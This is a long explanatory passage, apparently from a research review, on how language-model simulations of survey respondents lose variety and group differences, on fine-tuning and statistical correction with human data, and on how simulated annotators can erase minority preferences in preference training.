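Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.68. Subtracting 0.50 and rescaling gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 22%, 36% and 33%. With this method, the similarity between GPT-4o's distribution and the human one rose to 0.88. Product rankings also improved. The correlation with average human ratings reached 90% of the maximum that noise in the human data allowed, compared with about 82% for direct ratings.

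However, much of the restored spread may come from the formula, which spreads each reply over several ratings, rather than from disagreement. If a thousand simulated consumers all wrote the reply in the example, their combined ratings would still have a variance of about 0.9. The variance therefore partly depends on how ambiguous a sentence is to the embedding software, so a researcher can't use it to learn how much consumers differ.

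The human distributions were also easy to match, because average ratings were close to 4 in nearly every survey. When the researchers removed all demographic information from Gemini's prompts, its distributions matched even better (0.91, up from 0.80 with personas). But with the best set of reference statements, its correlation with people's product ratings fell from 92% to 50% of the attainable value. So a simulation can reproduce the usual spread of ratings while losing much of the information about which products people want.

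With demographics included, both models reproduced the effect of income reasonably well, and GPT-4o also reproduced the effect of age, but they reproduced differences by gender and region less accurately. The models exaggerated the differences between products. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on surveys the statements weren't adjusted for.

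### Generating claims before answering

Another approach has the model write out several opinions before it answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called ClaimSim. For each attribute of a persona, such as sex or education, the model writes five claims about the question and summarizes where they agree and conflict. It then answers the question with all the summaries in its prompt.

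The researchers tested ClaimSim with three models on 100 people and 16 questions from the World Values Survey. The answers became more varied, but ClaimSim came closest to the human distribution in only five of nine combinations of model and subject. With GPT-4o mini, the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution fell from 0.56 to 0.47 on gender but rose from 0.63 to 0.96 on politics. Accuracy for individuals did not reliably improve, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy on gender fell from 40% to 30%.

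On half of the questions, the claims supported the same side whatever the persona, so the models had no opposing views to draw on when they answered. For example, the claims always supported a government's right to use video surveillance in public places. Even when the claims conflicted, the models often gave their usual answer. One man in the survey agreed that university is more important for boys than for girls. ClaimSim's claim for men supported that view and its claim for people with his education supported equality, and the model then disagreed with the statement.

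### Life stories

The methods so far change how the model answers, but another approach is to give it a richer persona to answer as. In Anthology, a 2024 method, researchers have a base model respond to "Tell me about yourself" many times. They then ask each resulting character demographic questions and match the characters to real survey respondents.

Kang and colleagues extended these stories into interviews of about 2,500 tokens on average, using questions from an American oral-history project. A second model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as computer code. In one test, this check reduced the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Using longer stories and more of them also helped.

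The interviews helped mainly by widening the gap between the simulated parties, which the models had understated. When real Democrats and Republicans rated the Democratic Party's morality, intelligence and other traits, their ratings differed by 1.63 points. Across five base models, the gap was only 0.05 to 0.69 points with short personas and 0.70 to 1.26 with the interviews.

These base models had not lost variance within parties, so the interviews had none to restore. Dividing each party gap by its published size in standard deviations gives the standard deviation within parties. The resulting variance was 0.97 to 2.33 times the human variance with short personas and 0.91 to 1.91 times with the interviews. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, first wrote expert notes on each life story and then reasoned towards the person's most likely answer. Its party gap of 1.26 points was as good as the best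 base model's, but its variance within parties was only about 0.22 times the human variance. A detailed story does not prevent flattening if the model uses it to make a single best guess.

Stories can also introduce their own biases. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of the persona. With one kind of model-written persona, a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election predicted a Democratic sweep, although Trump won.

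A likely reason is that a model's default view affects the simulation twice. The model first describes the persona as a proud member of a close community, then predicts the person's vote from that description. Matching the personas to the census on age, race and education can't correct this, because the bias is in details that the census doesn't record. Lutz and colleagues found that replacing group labels with names, which avoids inventing a biography, did not make the simulated opinions more accurate.

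### Interviews and earlier survey answers

Details from real people avoid this problem. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts and survey responses to simulate each person. The participants repeated the surveys and experiments after two weeks, and their consistency provides a fair standard for the simulations. If people repeat 80% of their own answers and the simulations match 60%, for example, the simulations are 75% as accurate as the participants are at repeating their own answers.

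Structured surveys can provide similar information. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used a European survey of people aged 50 and over. It compared personas that contained seven demographic facts with personas that also contained the same person's answers to about 175 questions on health, work, money and family. The personas never included the answer the model had to predict.

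Personas with only demographics produced answers that clustered around the population average and included too few mistakes and "don't know" answers on financial knowledge questions. The longer personas reduced both faults but did not remove them, and extreme answers remained too rare.

Personas with survey answers also preserved more of the relations among answers. In an earlier American study, tolerance of financial risk, attention to the future and knowledge of retirement planning each predicted how much people saved, and the effect of each depended on the others. When the researchers repeated the analysis with simulated Americans, personas with and without survey answers reproduced the separate effects, but only those with survey answers reproduced any significant interactions. Some of the effects still had the wrong size or direction.

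Adding real details about a person to the persona can restore some variety even if the model always gives its best guess, because best guesses differ more from person to person when the details predict more of the answer. But if people's earlier answers raised the predictable share of the variance from 20% to 50%, the best guesses would still lack the other half. Garzón and colleagues told the model to "try to predict" each person's answer, which encourages best guesses. Even Pew's detailed digital twins lost much of their variety.

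The method requires interviewing people before simulating them, so it is useful for putting a new question to an existing panel but not for simulating a population that nobody has surveyed.

### When random noise looks like variety

A simulation can have the right spread of answers on every question and still get wrong which answers go together. Suppose a pollster asks 100 tenants whether they support a rent cap and a tax on empty homes. Half support each measure, and they are mostly the same people. A model answers yes to both questions for every tenant, so the pollster replaces its answers with independent coin tosses. This restores a roughly even split on each question, but not the overlap between supporters of the two measures.

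| Support | Human tenants | Original simulation | Coin tosses (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both measures | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| Only the rent cap | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Only the tax | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 25 |

The coin tosses match the human variance of 0.25 on both questions, but the correlation between the two answers falls from 0.6 to 0. A party planning to offer both measures would think that half of the tenants supported only one of them, when only a fifth do. If the pollster repeated the simulated survey, about half of the answers to each question would change.

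The same thing happens when a pollster draws each answer separately from a group's stated percentages. Answers within a group are then unrelated, so any remaining correlation comes from differences between groups.

Noise can even make a simulation score better. Simulated opinions are often too strongly correlated. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.6 in the simulation but 0.3 among people. Replacing a random 29% of the answers to each question with draws from that question's overall distribution would lower the simulated correlation to 0.3, because both of a simulated person's original answers would remain only about half the time (0.71²). The correlation would then match people's, but the simulated people would be no more realistic. Repeating the survey would reveal the problem, because answers that had been perfectly stable would now have a correlation of only 0.5 with their repeats.

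Bang and colleagues found this trade-off in real simulations. They used a survey in which Americans answered 14 political questions, and most answered them again ten days later. The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The error is the overall difference between simulated and human correlations, and the last two columns show simulated values divided by human ones.

| Source of answers | Correlation error | Correlation between unrelated issues | Consistency when asked again |
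| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sample of people | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Demographic persona | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| With a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| With an instruction to avoid the party line | 1.52 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| With a model-written life story | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Random draws from each party's answers | 1.97 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Latent-predisposition persona | 1.68 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

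Three of the common remedies reduced the error slightly but made the simulated people less consistent. Real respondents switched sides on a question in 8.1% of cases after ten days, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for simulated respondents under the best settings for each of the usual methods. A researcher who surveyed the simulated respondents twice would report a shift in opinion that had not occurred.

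Before scoring, the researchers adjusted every method's results to match the answer percentages from another sample of people within each party. The table therefore compares how well the methods preserve relations among answers, not whether prompting alone produces the right percentages.

### Personas with stable differences

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, the latent-predisposition persona. It starts with the usual demographics and party. Software then randomly assigns it a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and a set of departures from its party's views. One persona might be a strong Democrat who is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. Following Converse's account, personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line most often.

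These differences stay the same from one question to the next and when the survey is repeated. The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent, using the equivalent of a temperature of 0.15. This reverses the usual remedy, because it reduces randomness within each persona after adding differences between personas.

On Qwen, the method's correlation error was no lower than that of the noisier methods. But when the researchers compared methods at the same consistency, 90% of the human level, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. The new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three American surveys, although the lead was uncertain in one.

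The new personas did not fix the gap between parties by themselves. When the researchers adjusted the answers only to national percentages on the General Social Survey, demographic personas exaggerated the gap, to 1.18 times the human size in Qwen and 1.48 times in Google's Gemma. The new personas understated it, at 0.65 times in Qwen and 0.76 times in Gemma.

The new personas also reduced overreaction to news stories in an experiment on framing, but they still reacted more strongly than people did. A story shifted people's support for spending on its subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. With Qwen, it shifted the support of demographic personas by 0.64 standard deviations and that of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas beat the alternatives when the researchers used national percentages, but not when they used percentages within each party.

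The language model may contribute little to the improvement. When the researchers applied the same random differences directly to Qwen's answer probabilities, without describing them in the prompt, they got most of the benefit. This barely helped with Gemma, so Gemma did turn the descriptions into more coherent answers.

In either case, the differences come from the researchers' assumptions about how people vary. The method can't reveal which Democrats are conservative on climate, and a political scientist can't use it to test Converse's theory, because the researchers have already built the theory into the personas.

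### Which method suits which purpose

Asking the model directly is usually the best of these methods for estimating the percentages on a single question, and it doesn't require simulated respondents. Asking for many answers, with or without probabilities, is enough to get a list of possible objections to a product. Similarity ratings suit a company that wants to rank early product ideas and read the reasons, as long as it doesn't treat the spread of ratings as a measure of disagreement among customers.

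A researcher who wants to know how answers relate to each other needs personas that differ in stable ways. Earlier answers from the same people, when available, are the best source of such differences. Latent predispositions can replace them when the goal is to test a questionnaire or a method of analysis, since a plausible population may be enough for that. Life stories from base models are worth trying when party differences are too small, but a researcher should first check the stories for political and social bias. The case for ClaimSim or a higher temperature is weakest, because both can vary the answers without making them more like people's.

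## What can human data correct?

A pollster who can afford some interviews has two options beyond changing the prompt or the sampling. They can train the model on human answers before running the simulation, or leave the model alone and use the human answers afterwards to correct a result, such as average support for a policy.

### Training on percentages instead of single answers

Suppose 70% of a group approve of a policy and 30% disapprove. Researchers who train a model only on the most common answer teach it that the whole group approves. They can avoid this by using every person's answer as a separate example, or by training on the percentages directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, chose the percentages and trained their models to minimize

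loss = sum over answers of p(human) × ln[p(human) / p(model)]

where p(human) is the share of the group that gave an answer and p(model) is the probability the model assigns to it. In the example, the loss is 0 if the model gives "approve" 70% and 0.78 if it gives 99%. Soft Preference Learning also protects minority answers, but it does so by limiting how far training sharpens raters' preferences. Here the minority answers are part of the target.

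Ordinary cross-entropy training on separate examples would lead to the same 70/30 split. Percentages are more compact, and researchers can use them without access to individual answers. But percentages don't show which answers came from the same person, so a model can't learn from them how a person's opinions are related.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on data covering 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 22 groups, such as people living in the South. They tested the models on Pew questions about new topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. The ranges cover the four models, and the last column gives the distance between the human sample and a random resample of the same people.

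| Test questions | Equal shares for every answer | Best prompt | After fine-tuning | Human resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New topics, Pew | 0.178 | 0.138 to 0.173 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.031 |
| General Social Survey | 0.208 | 0.160 to 0.206 | 0.096 to 0.121 | 0.033 |

By these averages, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 42%, although the paper gives 46% as the upper figure. The remaining distance was about three times what sampling error alone would produce.

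### New questions and new groups

The improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human resample for the groups in the training data, and 45% for four age groups that were not. Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers changed correctly with the group in the prompt, because it might have learned only how Americans in general answer surveys. People's opinions differ more as the difference in their education grows. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, while the original model did not.

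More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. The researchers estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would reduce the distance for one model to 0.07, which is still more than twice that of the human resample.

Results across countries are similar but less encouraging. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on the distribution of answers in each country. Their method beat the alternatives on new questions, new countries and a new survey. But even their best models struggled, especially with new questions, which are the ones a pollster would most want to simulate.

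A model trained on a small survey also has to be more accurate than the survey itself, because the human answers already provide an estimate. Huang, Li and Shao report in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that ordinary fine-tuning mostly fits the training distributions and does not easily exceed their accuracy. Their alternative also trains the model on how the distribution of answers shifts from one background to another.

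A model that predicts group percentages better does not necessarily simulate individual respondents better. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on Suh and colleagues' data and had them answer two other Pew questions as individuals. The simulated averages were off by 45% and 33% of the true values, compared with 48% and 31% for models that received only demographic prompts. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that a model can be good at estimation but poor at emulation.

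### A preregistered test in Baltimore

Published survey results may be in a model's training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents were asked 22 questions in the Baltimore Area Survey. GPT-4.1 simulated 1,271 respondents, each based on the profile of a participant in the 2025 survey, including that person's answers to 258 questions. One of the 22 questions, on whether any windows had been open in the past 24 hours, was also among those 258, and every simulated respondent repeated the 2025 answer in its profile.

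The researchers wanted to know whether simulations could help choose questions for a survey. A question is less useful if nearly everybody gives the same answer, so they predicted how much the answers to each question would vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean variance was 0.06 among simulated respondents and 0.10 among people. About 85% of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of people, and every simulated respondent said they never cycled.

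The simulation was also poor at ranking the questions by variance. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ranking, too low to pass the preregistered test. Fine-tuning on the answers of 85 people raised the correlation enough to pass, to 0.44 when the answers came from the 2025 survey and 0.43 when they came from the 2024 survey.

Bafna and colleagues' figures suggest that fine-tuning corrected the amount of variance better than the ranking of questions by variance, although they conclude that it recovered the ranking and still understated the amount. The mean variance rose to 0.09, close to the human value, but the ranking's correlation with the human ranking remained far below the 0.92 between two halves of the human sample. Simply using the variance of the most similarly worded question from 2025 gave a correlation of 0.43, and the fine-tuned models' rankings failed the test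 if the researchers removed any one of four questions.

Fine-tuning also added some variety that did not match the variation in human answers. The distribution of simulated answers still differed significantly from the human one on 21 of the 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other. Both fine-tuned models did worse than the original on the question of how many neighbours people know by name.

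The simulations were more useful for other choices. Without fine-tuning, their ranking of the questions correlated with the human ranking at 0.71 for average answers and 0.88 for differences between city and county residents. A survey designer could use the simulations to find questions whose answers are likely to cluster at one end of the scale. For other group comparisons, though, they mostly predicted which group would score higher, not which questions would produce the largest gaps.

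### Correcting an average after the simulation

A pollster can also correct a simulated average without changing the model. This requires a random sample of people, each with a simulated counterpart, and the formula

corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

where the last term covers only the people in the sample. Suppose 70% of the whole simulated population support a policy. Among 100 people who answer the real survey, 55% support it, compared with 72% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation overstated support by 17 points in this sample, so the corrected figure is 70 − 17 = 53%.

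The same calculation in a different order makes the simulation's contribution clearer:

55 + (70 − 72) = 53

The 100 people's own answers put support at 55%. Their simulated counterparts were 2 points more supportive than the simulated population, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many likely supporters. Subtracting those 2 points gives an estimate of 53%. The simulation contributes only this adjustment. If it had overstated everyone's support by another ten points, both simulated figures would have risen by ten and the estimate would still be 53%.

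The formula gives full weight to the simulation. A more general version, called prediction-powered inference, multiplies every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With a λ of 0.3, the example becomes 55 + 0.3 × (70 − 72) = 54.4%. The weight affects the estimate's precision but doesn't introduce a bias, because it applies equally to both simulated averages.

### Why the gain depends on predicting individuals

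The 2-point adjustment is informative only if the simulation can tell which people are more likely to support the policy. If the simulated answers are unrelated to the answers of the people they represent, the adjustment is just noise. With unlimited simulated respondents, the variance of the corrected average is

variance = Var(human answer − λ × simulated answer) / n

where n is the number of people in the sample. The best λ is r × (standard deviation of human answers / standard deviation of simulated answers), where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their counterparts. Substituting it gives

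variance = (1 − r²) × Var(human answer) / n

so n people are worth n / (1 − r²) people without a simulation.

For the European simulations described earlier, r was 0.28 for the better model, so 1 − r² is 0.92, and 100 people with simulations give about as much precision as 108 without them. In the example, the margin of error would fall from 9.8 points to 9.4. For 100 people to give as much precision as 200, r would have to be 0.71. The ordinary regression in the same study reached 0.44, which would make 100 people equivalent to 124, but researchers can fit such a regression only after many people have answered the question.

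Giving the simulation full weight (λ = 1) can make the estimate worse than using no simulation. If r is 0.28 and the simulated answers have 87% of the human variance, as they did on average in the European study, the best λ is about 0.3. With a λ of 1, surveying 100 people would give an estimate only as precise as surveying about 74 people without the simulation.

Krsteski and colleagues measured these gains with four small models. They simulated how many calories Americans had eaten in a day and how they had answered the two Pew questions mentioned earlier, and used 100 human answers for each correction. The table shows the average error over the three questions as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows how much larger a human sample would have to be to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

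| Simulation method | Error before correction (%) | Error after correction (%) | Gain in effective sample size (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics only | 55.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 to 6.1 |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 50.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 to 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Suh and colleagues' data | 86.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves of the same survey | 34.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 to 2.8 |

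The reduction in error probably comes mostly from the people's answers. A plain average of the same 100 answers would also be unbiased, and the best weight on the simulation averaged 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. When the researchers gave the simulation full weight, the effective sample size fell by a third or more on average.

The largest gain, 14.2%, came from simulated diets that were off by 82% before correction. Each persona described a person's usual behaviour, based on what that person had eaten on another day, so the personas probably helped identify who ate more than others. A simulation can therefore be useful for correction even if its average is badly wrong.

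Simple background information, such as party, might have done better than the language models on one of the Pew questions, which asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. The correlation between people's party and their answers was 0.51. Using party alone in the same formula would have increased the effective sample size by about 28%, compared with 1.0% to 2.6% for the language models. Pollsters often weight their samples by party already, so they should check whether a simulation adds anything beyond that weighting.

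### Dividing a fixed number of human answers

A pollster with 1,000 human answers can use some to train the model and the rest for correction. The two groups must be separate, because a model's error on answers it was trained on will look too small. Krsteski and colleagues tried several divisions of 1,000 answers from the diet survey. The error was lowest when they used 20% for training and 80% for correction. The average error was 3.0% when they used 60% or more for training and 1.2% when they used 20% or less. Training on a larger share improved the precision per correction answer by only about 1%.

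They conclude that most of the answers should go to correction. The variance formula suggests that, for a single average, even 20% may be too much for training. If a share f of the people go to training, only (1 − f) × n remain for correction, and they are worth

(1 − f) × n / (1 − r²)

This is more than n only if r² is greater than f. Using 20% for training would therefore help only if r exceeded 0.45, and using 80% only if it exceeded 0.89. The largest gain in the table implies an r of about 0.35. A pollster who wanted only this average would probably do better using all 1,000 answers directly.

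Training is easier to justify if the pollster will use the model for many later questions, because the same training then helps with all of them. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning if the goal is the best model for follow-up questions.

### Learning a correction from all the simulated answers

Another approach is to train a separate program to predict human answers from simulated ones. The program can learn from earlier questions and then correct the simulated answers to a question that no one in the human sample has answered. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a small neural network to predict the average human answer to a question from its text, in numerical form, and 50 simulated answers from GPT-4o.

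Most such methods reduce the simulated answers to one number, which discards information. Fifty answers of 3 have the same average as 25 answers of 1 and 25 of 5, but the second set might mean that people's average is further from 3. The full list determines its average, so the best possible prediction from the list is at least as good as the best one from the average. But the network needs enough training data to learn that prediction. On one set of Pew questions, giving it a longer list of 400 answers from eight models increased its error by about a third.

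With 50 answers, the method reduced the error in GPT-4o's predicted averages by 44% to 58% on three datasets. On all three, using the full list of answers also gave lower errors than using only their average. But the simulated answers don't account for all of the improvement, since a network given only the question text achieved about half of it on the Pew questions. The dataset with the smallest improvement, a survey of about 2,000 Americans, had only 84 questions for training and 21 for testing.

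Jiang and Liu also predicted individual people's answers, using one simulated answer from each of eight models. This did little to restore the spread of opinion. The Wasserstein distance from the human distribution fell from 0.354 to 0.336 on the survey of 2,000 Americans and rose from 0.764 to 0.769 on the Pew questions. It fell much more on a set of school mathematics questions, where the target was the average answer of similar students. The likely reason is that the network learned to minimize squared error, which favours best guesses over realistic variety.

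The individual predictions also suggest that the correlation of 0.28 in the European study was not unusually low. Before correction, GPT-4o's answers had an average correlation with people's of 0.29 on the survey of 2,000 Americans and 0.16 on the Pew questions. At those correlations, combining GPT-4o's answers with those of 100 people would be as informative as surveying about 109 people in the first case and 103 in the second.

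### What a corrected average leaves unrepaired

Correcting an average does not change the simulated respondents. In the earlier example, 70% of them still support the policy after the pollster corrects the figure to 53%. Subtracting the same amount from every simulated answer on a numerical scale would fix the average but leave the variance unchanged.

The method can't recover opinions missing from the simulation. None of Pew's digital twins wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, although 11% of people did. If a pollster used 100 people to correct that percentage, the simulated figures would all be zero, so the result would be the share among those 100 people. Its margin of error would be about 6 points, the same as without the simulation.

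Errors within groups can also remain when the overall average is right. In the invented town, the simulated and human populations both average 3, so the expected correction is zero and the simulated tenants and owners stay half a point too far from the middle. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied one overall correction to the diet survey. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, and also fell in the five racial and income groups they examined, but it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

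Correcting each group separately requires enough people from each group in the human sample. A group that makes up 3% of the population will have about three members in a random sample of 100, which is too few for a useful correction. Krsteski and colleagues warn that a sparse or unrepresentative human sample can pull the results towards the majority and increase the errors for minorities.

Relations between answers need their own corrections. Researchers can correct a correlation or a regression estimate in the same way if the people in the human sample have answered all the questions involved. A survey of 15 questions has 105 pairs of questions, and correcting the correlation for every pair would still not change any simulated respondent's answers. A researcher who then looks at how simulated supporters of a rent cap answered a question about a tax on empty homes is using uncorrected data.

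## What happens to minority preferences when simulated annotators label the data?

Developers also use simulated judgments to train other models. Preference fine-tuning requires many comparisons between answers, and a language model acting as a simulated annotator can supply them far more cheaply than human raters. For example, a GPT model judged some of the comparisons in the DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct. If such judgments leave out a minority's preferences, a model trained on them may leave them out too.

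### From a judgment to a trained model

Preference fine-tuning works as before, except that a language model picks the better candidate answer. Developers sometimes combine several of these choices into a single label by majority vote. They use the labels to train the reward model, then use the reward model to train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy at this stage.

A minority's preference can disappear at any of these steps. The candidates may not include an answer that the minority would choose, or the annotator may pick the majority's answer too often. A majority vote then hides whatever disagreement remains, and optimization can turn a modest difference in reward into near certainty that the model will give the higher-reward answer.

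Majority voting removes more of the minority's preference from the labels as the panel grows. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If one randomly chosen person judges each comparison, about 60% of the labels will favour A. If five people vote, A wins 68% of the time, and with 25 people it wins 85% of the time.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, criticize major public preference datasets for using either one annotator per comparison or a single combined label. Both practices hide whether people disagree about a particular comparison. But using one annotator per comparison still preserves a 60/40 split in opinion across many similar comparisons, whereas voting exaggerates it.

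### When annotators turn a 60/40 split into 90/10

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Answer A offers secular comfort, and answer B refers to the person's faith. In this invented example, 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, but simulated annotators choose A 90% of the time. The difference between the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry model is

human labels: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

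simulated labels: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, standard tuning would make the chatbot give A 98.3% of the time with the human labels and more than 99.99% of the time with the simulated ones. Soft Preference Learning, which weights variety separately, would reproduce the split in the labels if that weight were 1. The table shows how often the chatbot would give the faith-based answer at different weights.

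| Weight on variety | Human labels (%) | Simulated labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (standard tuning) | 1.7 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |

Standard tuning removes nearly all the faith-based answers even when people provide the labels, so switching to simulated annotators lowers their share by less than 2 percentage points. With the method that reproduces the split, the switch lowers it by 30 points. Flattened labels therefore do the most damage to the methods meant to protect minorities. A developer who tested simulated labels only with standard tuning could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

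Standard tuning is more sensitive to errors about which answer has the majority than the method that reproduces the split between answers. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but only 45% of simulated annotators do. Replacing the people with simulated annotators would cut the share of A from 88% to 12% under standard tuning, but only from 55% to 45% under the other method.

All these figures describe the theoretical optimum, which real training probably doesn't reach. An annotator could also be worse than the one in the example. If it ran at temperature zero and always chose A, the labels would contain no trace of the 40%'s preference, and no weight on variety could recover it.

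### Candidates that a minority would not choose

A simulated annotator is also limited by the answers it has to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well such answers cover people's values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests to a chatbot. For most requests, they prepared replies that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

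People in every country varied widely in the replies they preferred. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional reply 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The prompt didn't name the values, so the models could evidently express them but rarely did by default.

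The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o as an annotator that always chose the reply closer to that value. With ordinary candidate replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more often than the originals. With the more varied candidates, they beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Even an annotator that consistently favours a minority's preference can't teach a model much if the candidates barely differ in how well they match it.

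GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so its mistakes may have inflated the success rates. On a hand-labelled test, it was right 86% of the time about which reply was more secular or traditional, and 78% of the time on the other dimension. The experiment supports the claim about candidates, but it doesn't show that the models learned what real people with those values prefer.

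### Can models tell when people will disagree?

If a model predicted that people would split 60/40 on a comparison, developers could train the reward model on that percentage, much as Suh and colleagues trained models on survey percentages. They would not need human raters, but the predicted percentages would have to be accurate.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models capture annotator disagreement about hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared models in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Asking for the percentage of annotators who would give a label worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On the items where people disagreed most, stated percentages were closer to the human split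 in 98% of the comparisons between the two methods. This matches the earlier finding that post-trained models are better at estimation than at emulation. Developers who sample repeated judgments from a simulated annotator therefore hide more disagreement than those who ask for percentages.

The researchers also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. DeepSeek had trained R1 with rewards for answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. On the most contested items, where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason longer rarely helped. But when ordinary chat models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions improved in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not what makes the predictions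 worse.

In 40 examples that Ni and colleagues read closely, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way. The chat models more often took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from training that rewards models for solving problems with one correct answer. But four of the five reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's output rather than from those rewards directly, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

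The harm was also less clear for chatbot preferences, the task closest to preference fine-tuning. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of annotators on contested items when the prompts contained no examples.

| | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.202 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning models | 0.240 | 0.222 |

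These errors are large. On every contested item, between a third and two-thirds of people gave each answer, so always predicting 50% would have an error of at most 0.167. This comparison unfairly favors the 50% rule because the researchers selected the items for disagreement. Even so, the models' predictions evidently often failed to show that an item was contested. If a model predicted 80% support for an answer that 60% of people prefer, training on that percentage would still cut the minority's share from 40% to 20%.

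Small models fine-tuned on human labels had errors of only 0.094 and 0.109 on the contested chatbot preferences. But on a random selection of chatbot comparisons, their predicted disagreement was almost uncorrelated with actual disagreement (0.003 and 0.020). The fine-tuned models may have predicted a nearly even split for every comparison. The large models' correlations were higher but still weak, averaging 0.14 to 0.18. Developers can't yet reliably use either kind of model to decide which comparisons to send to people.

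### Disagreement among models on safety

Many simulated annotators judge whether an answer is safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Alibaba label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons. Any two models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the replies.

The researchers expect people to disagree more than the models do. They cite two earlier studies as finding this about safety, although the title of one refers to sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm rather than safety. They did not have a group of people relabel the same replies, so the evidence for this difference is weak. Disagreement between five models is also a poor guide to what a developer would get from one model, because its labels will mostly repeat a single view.

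Oesterling and colleagues also examined which views a majority vote removes from human safety labels. They used DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations. For each demographic group, they fitted simple rules that predicted when most of its members would call a conversation unsafe, then compared these with rules for the whole panel. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

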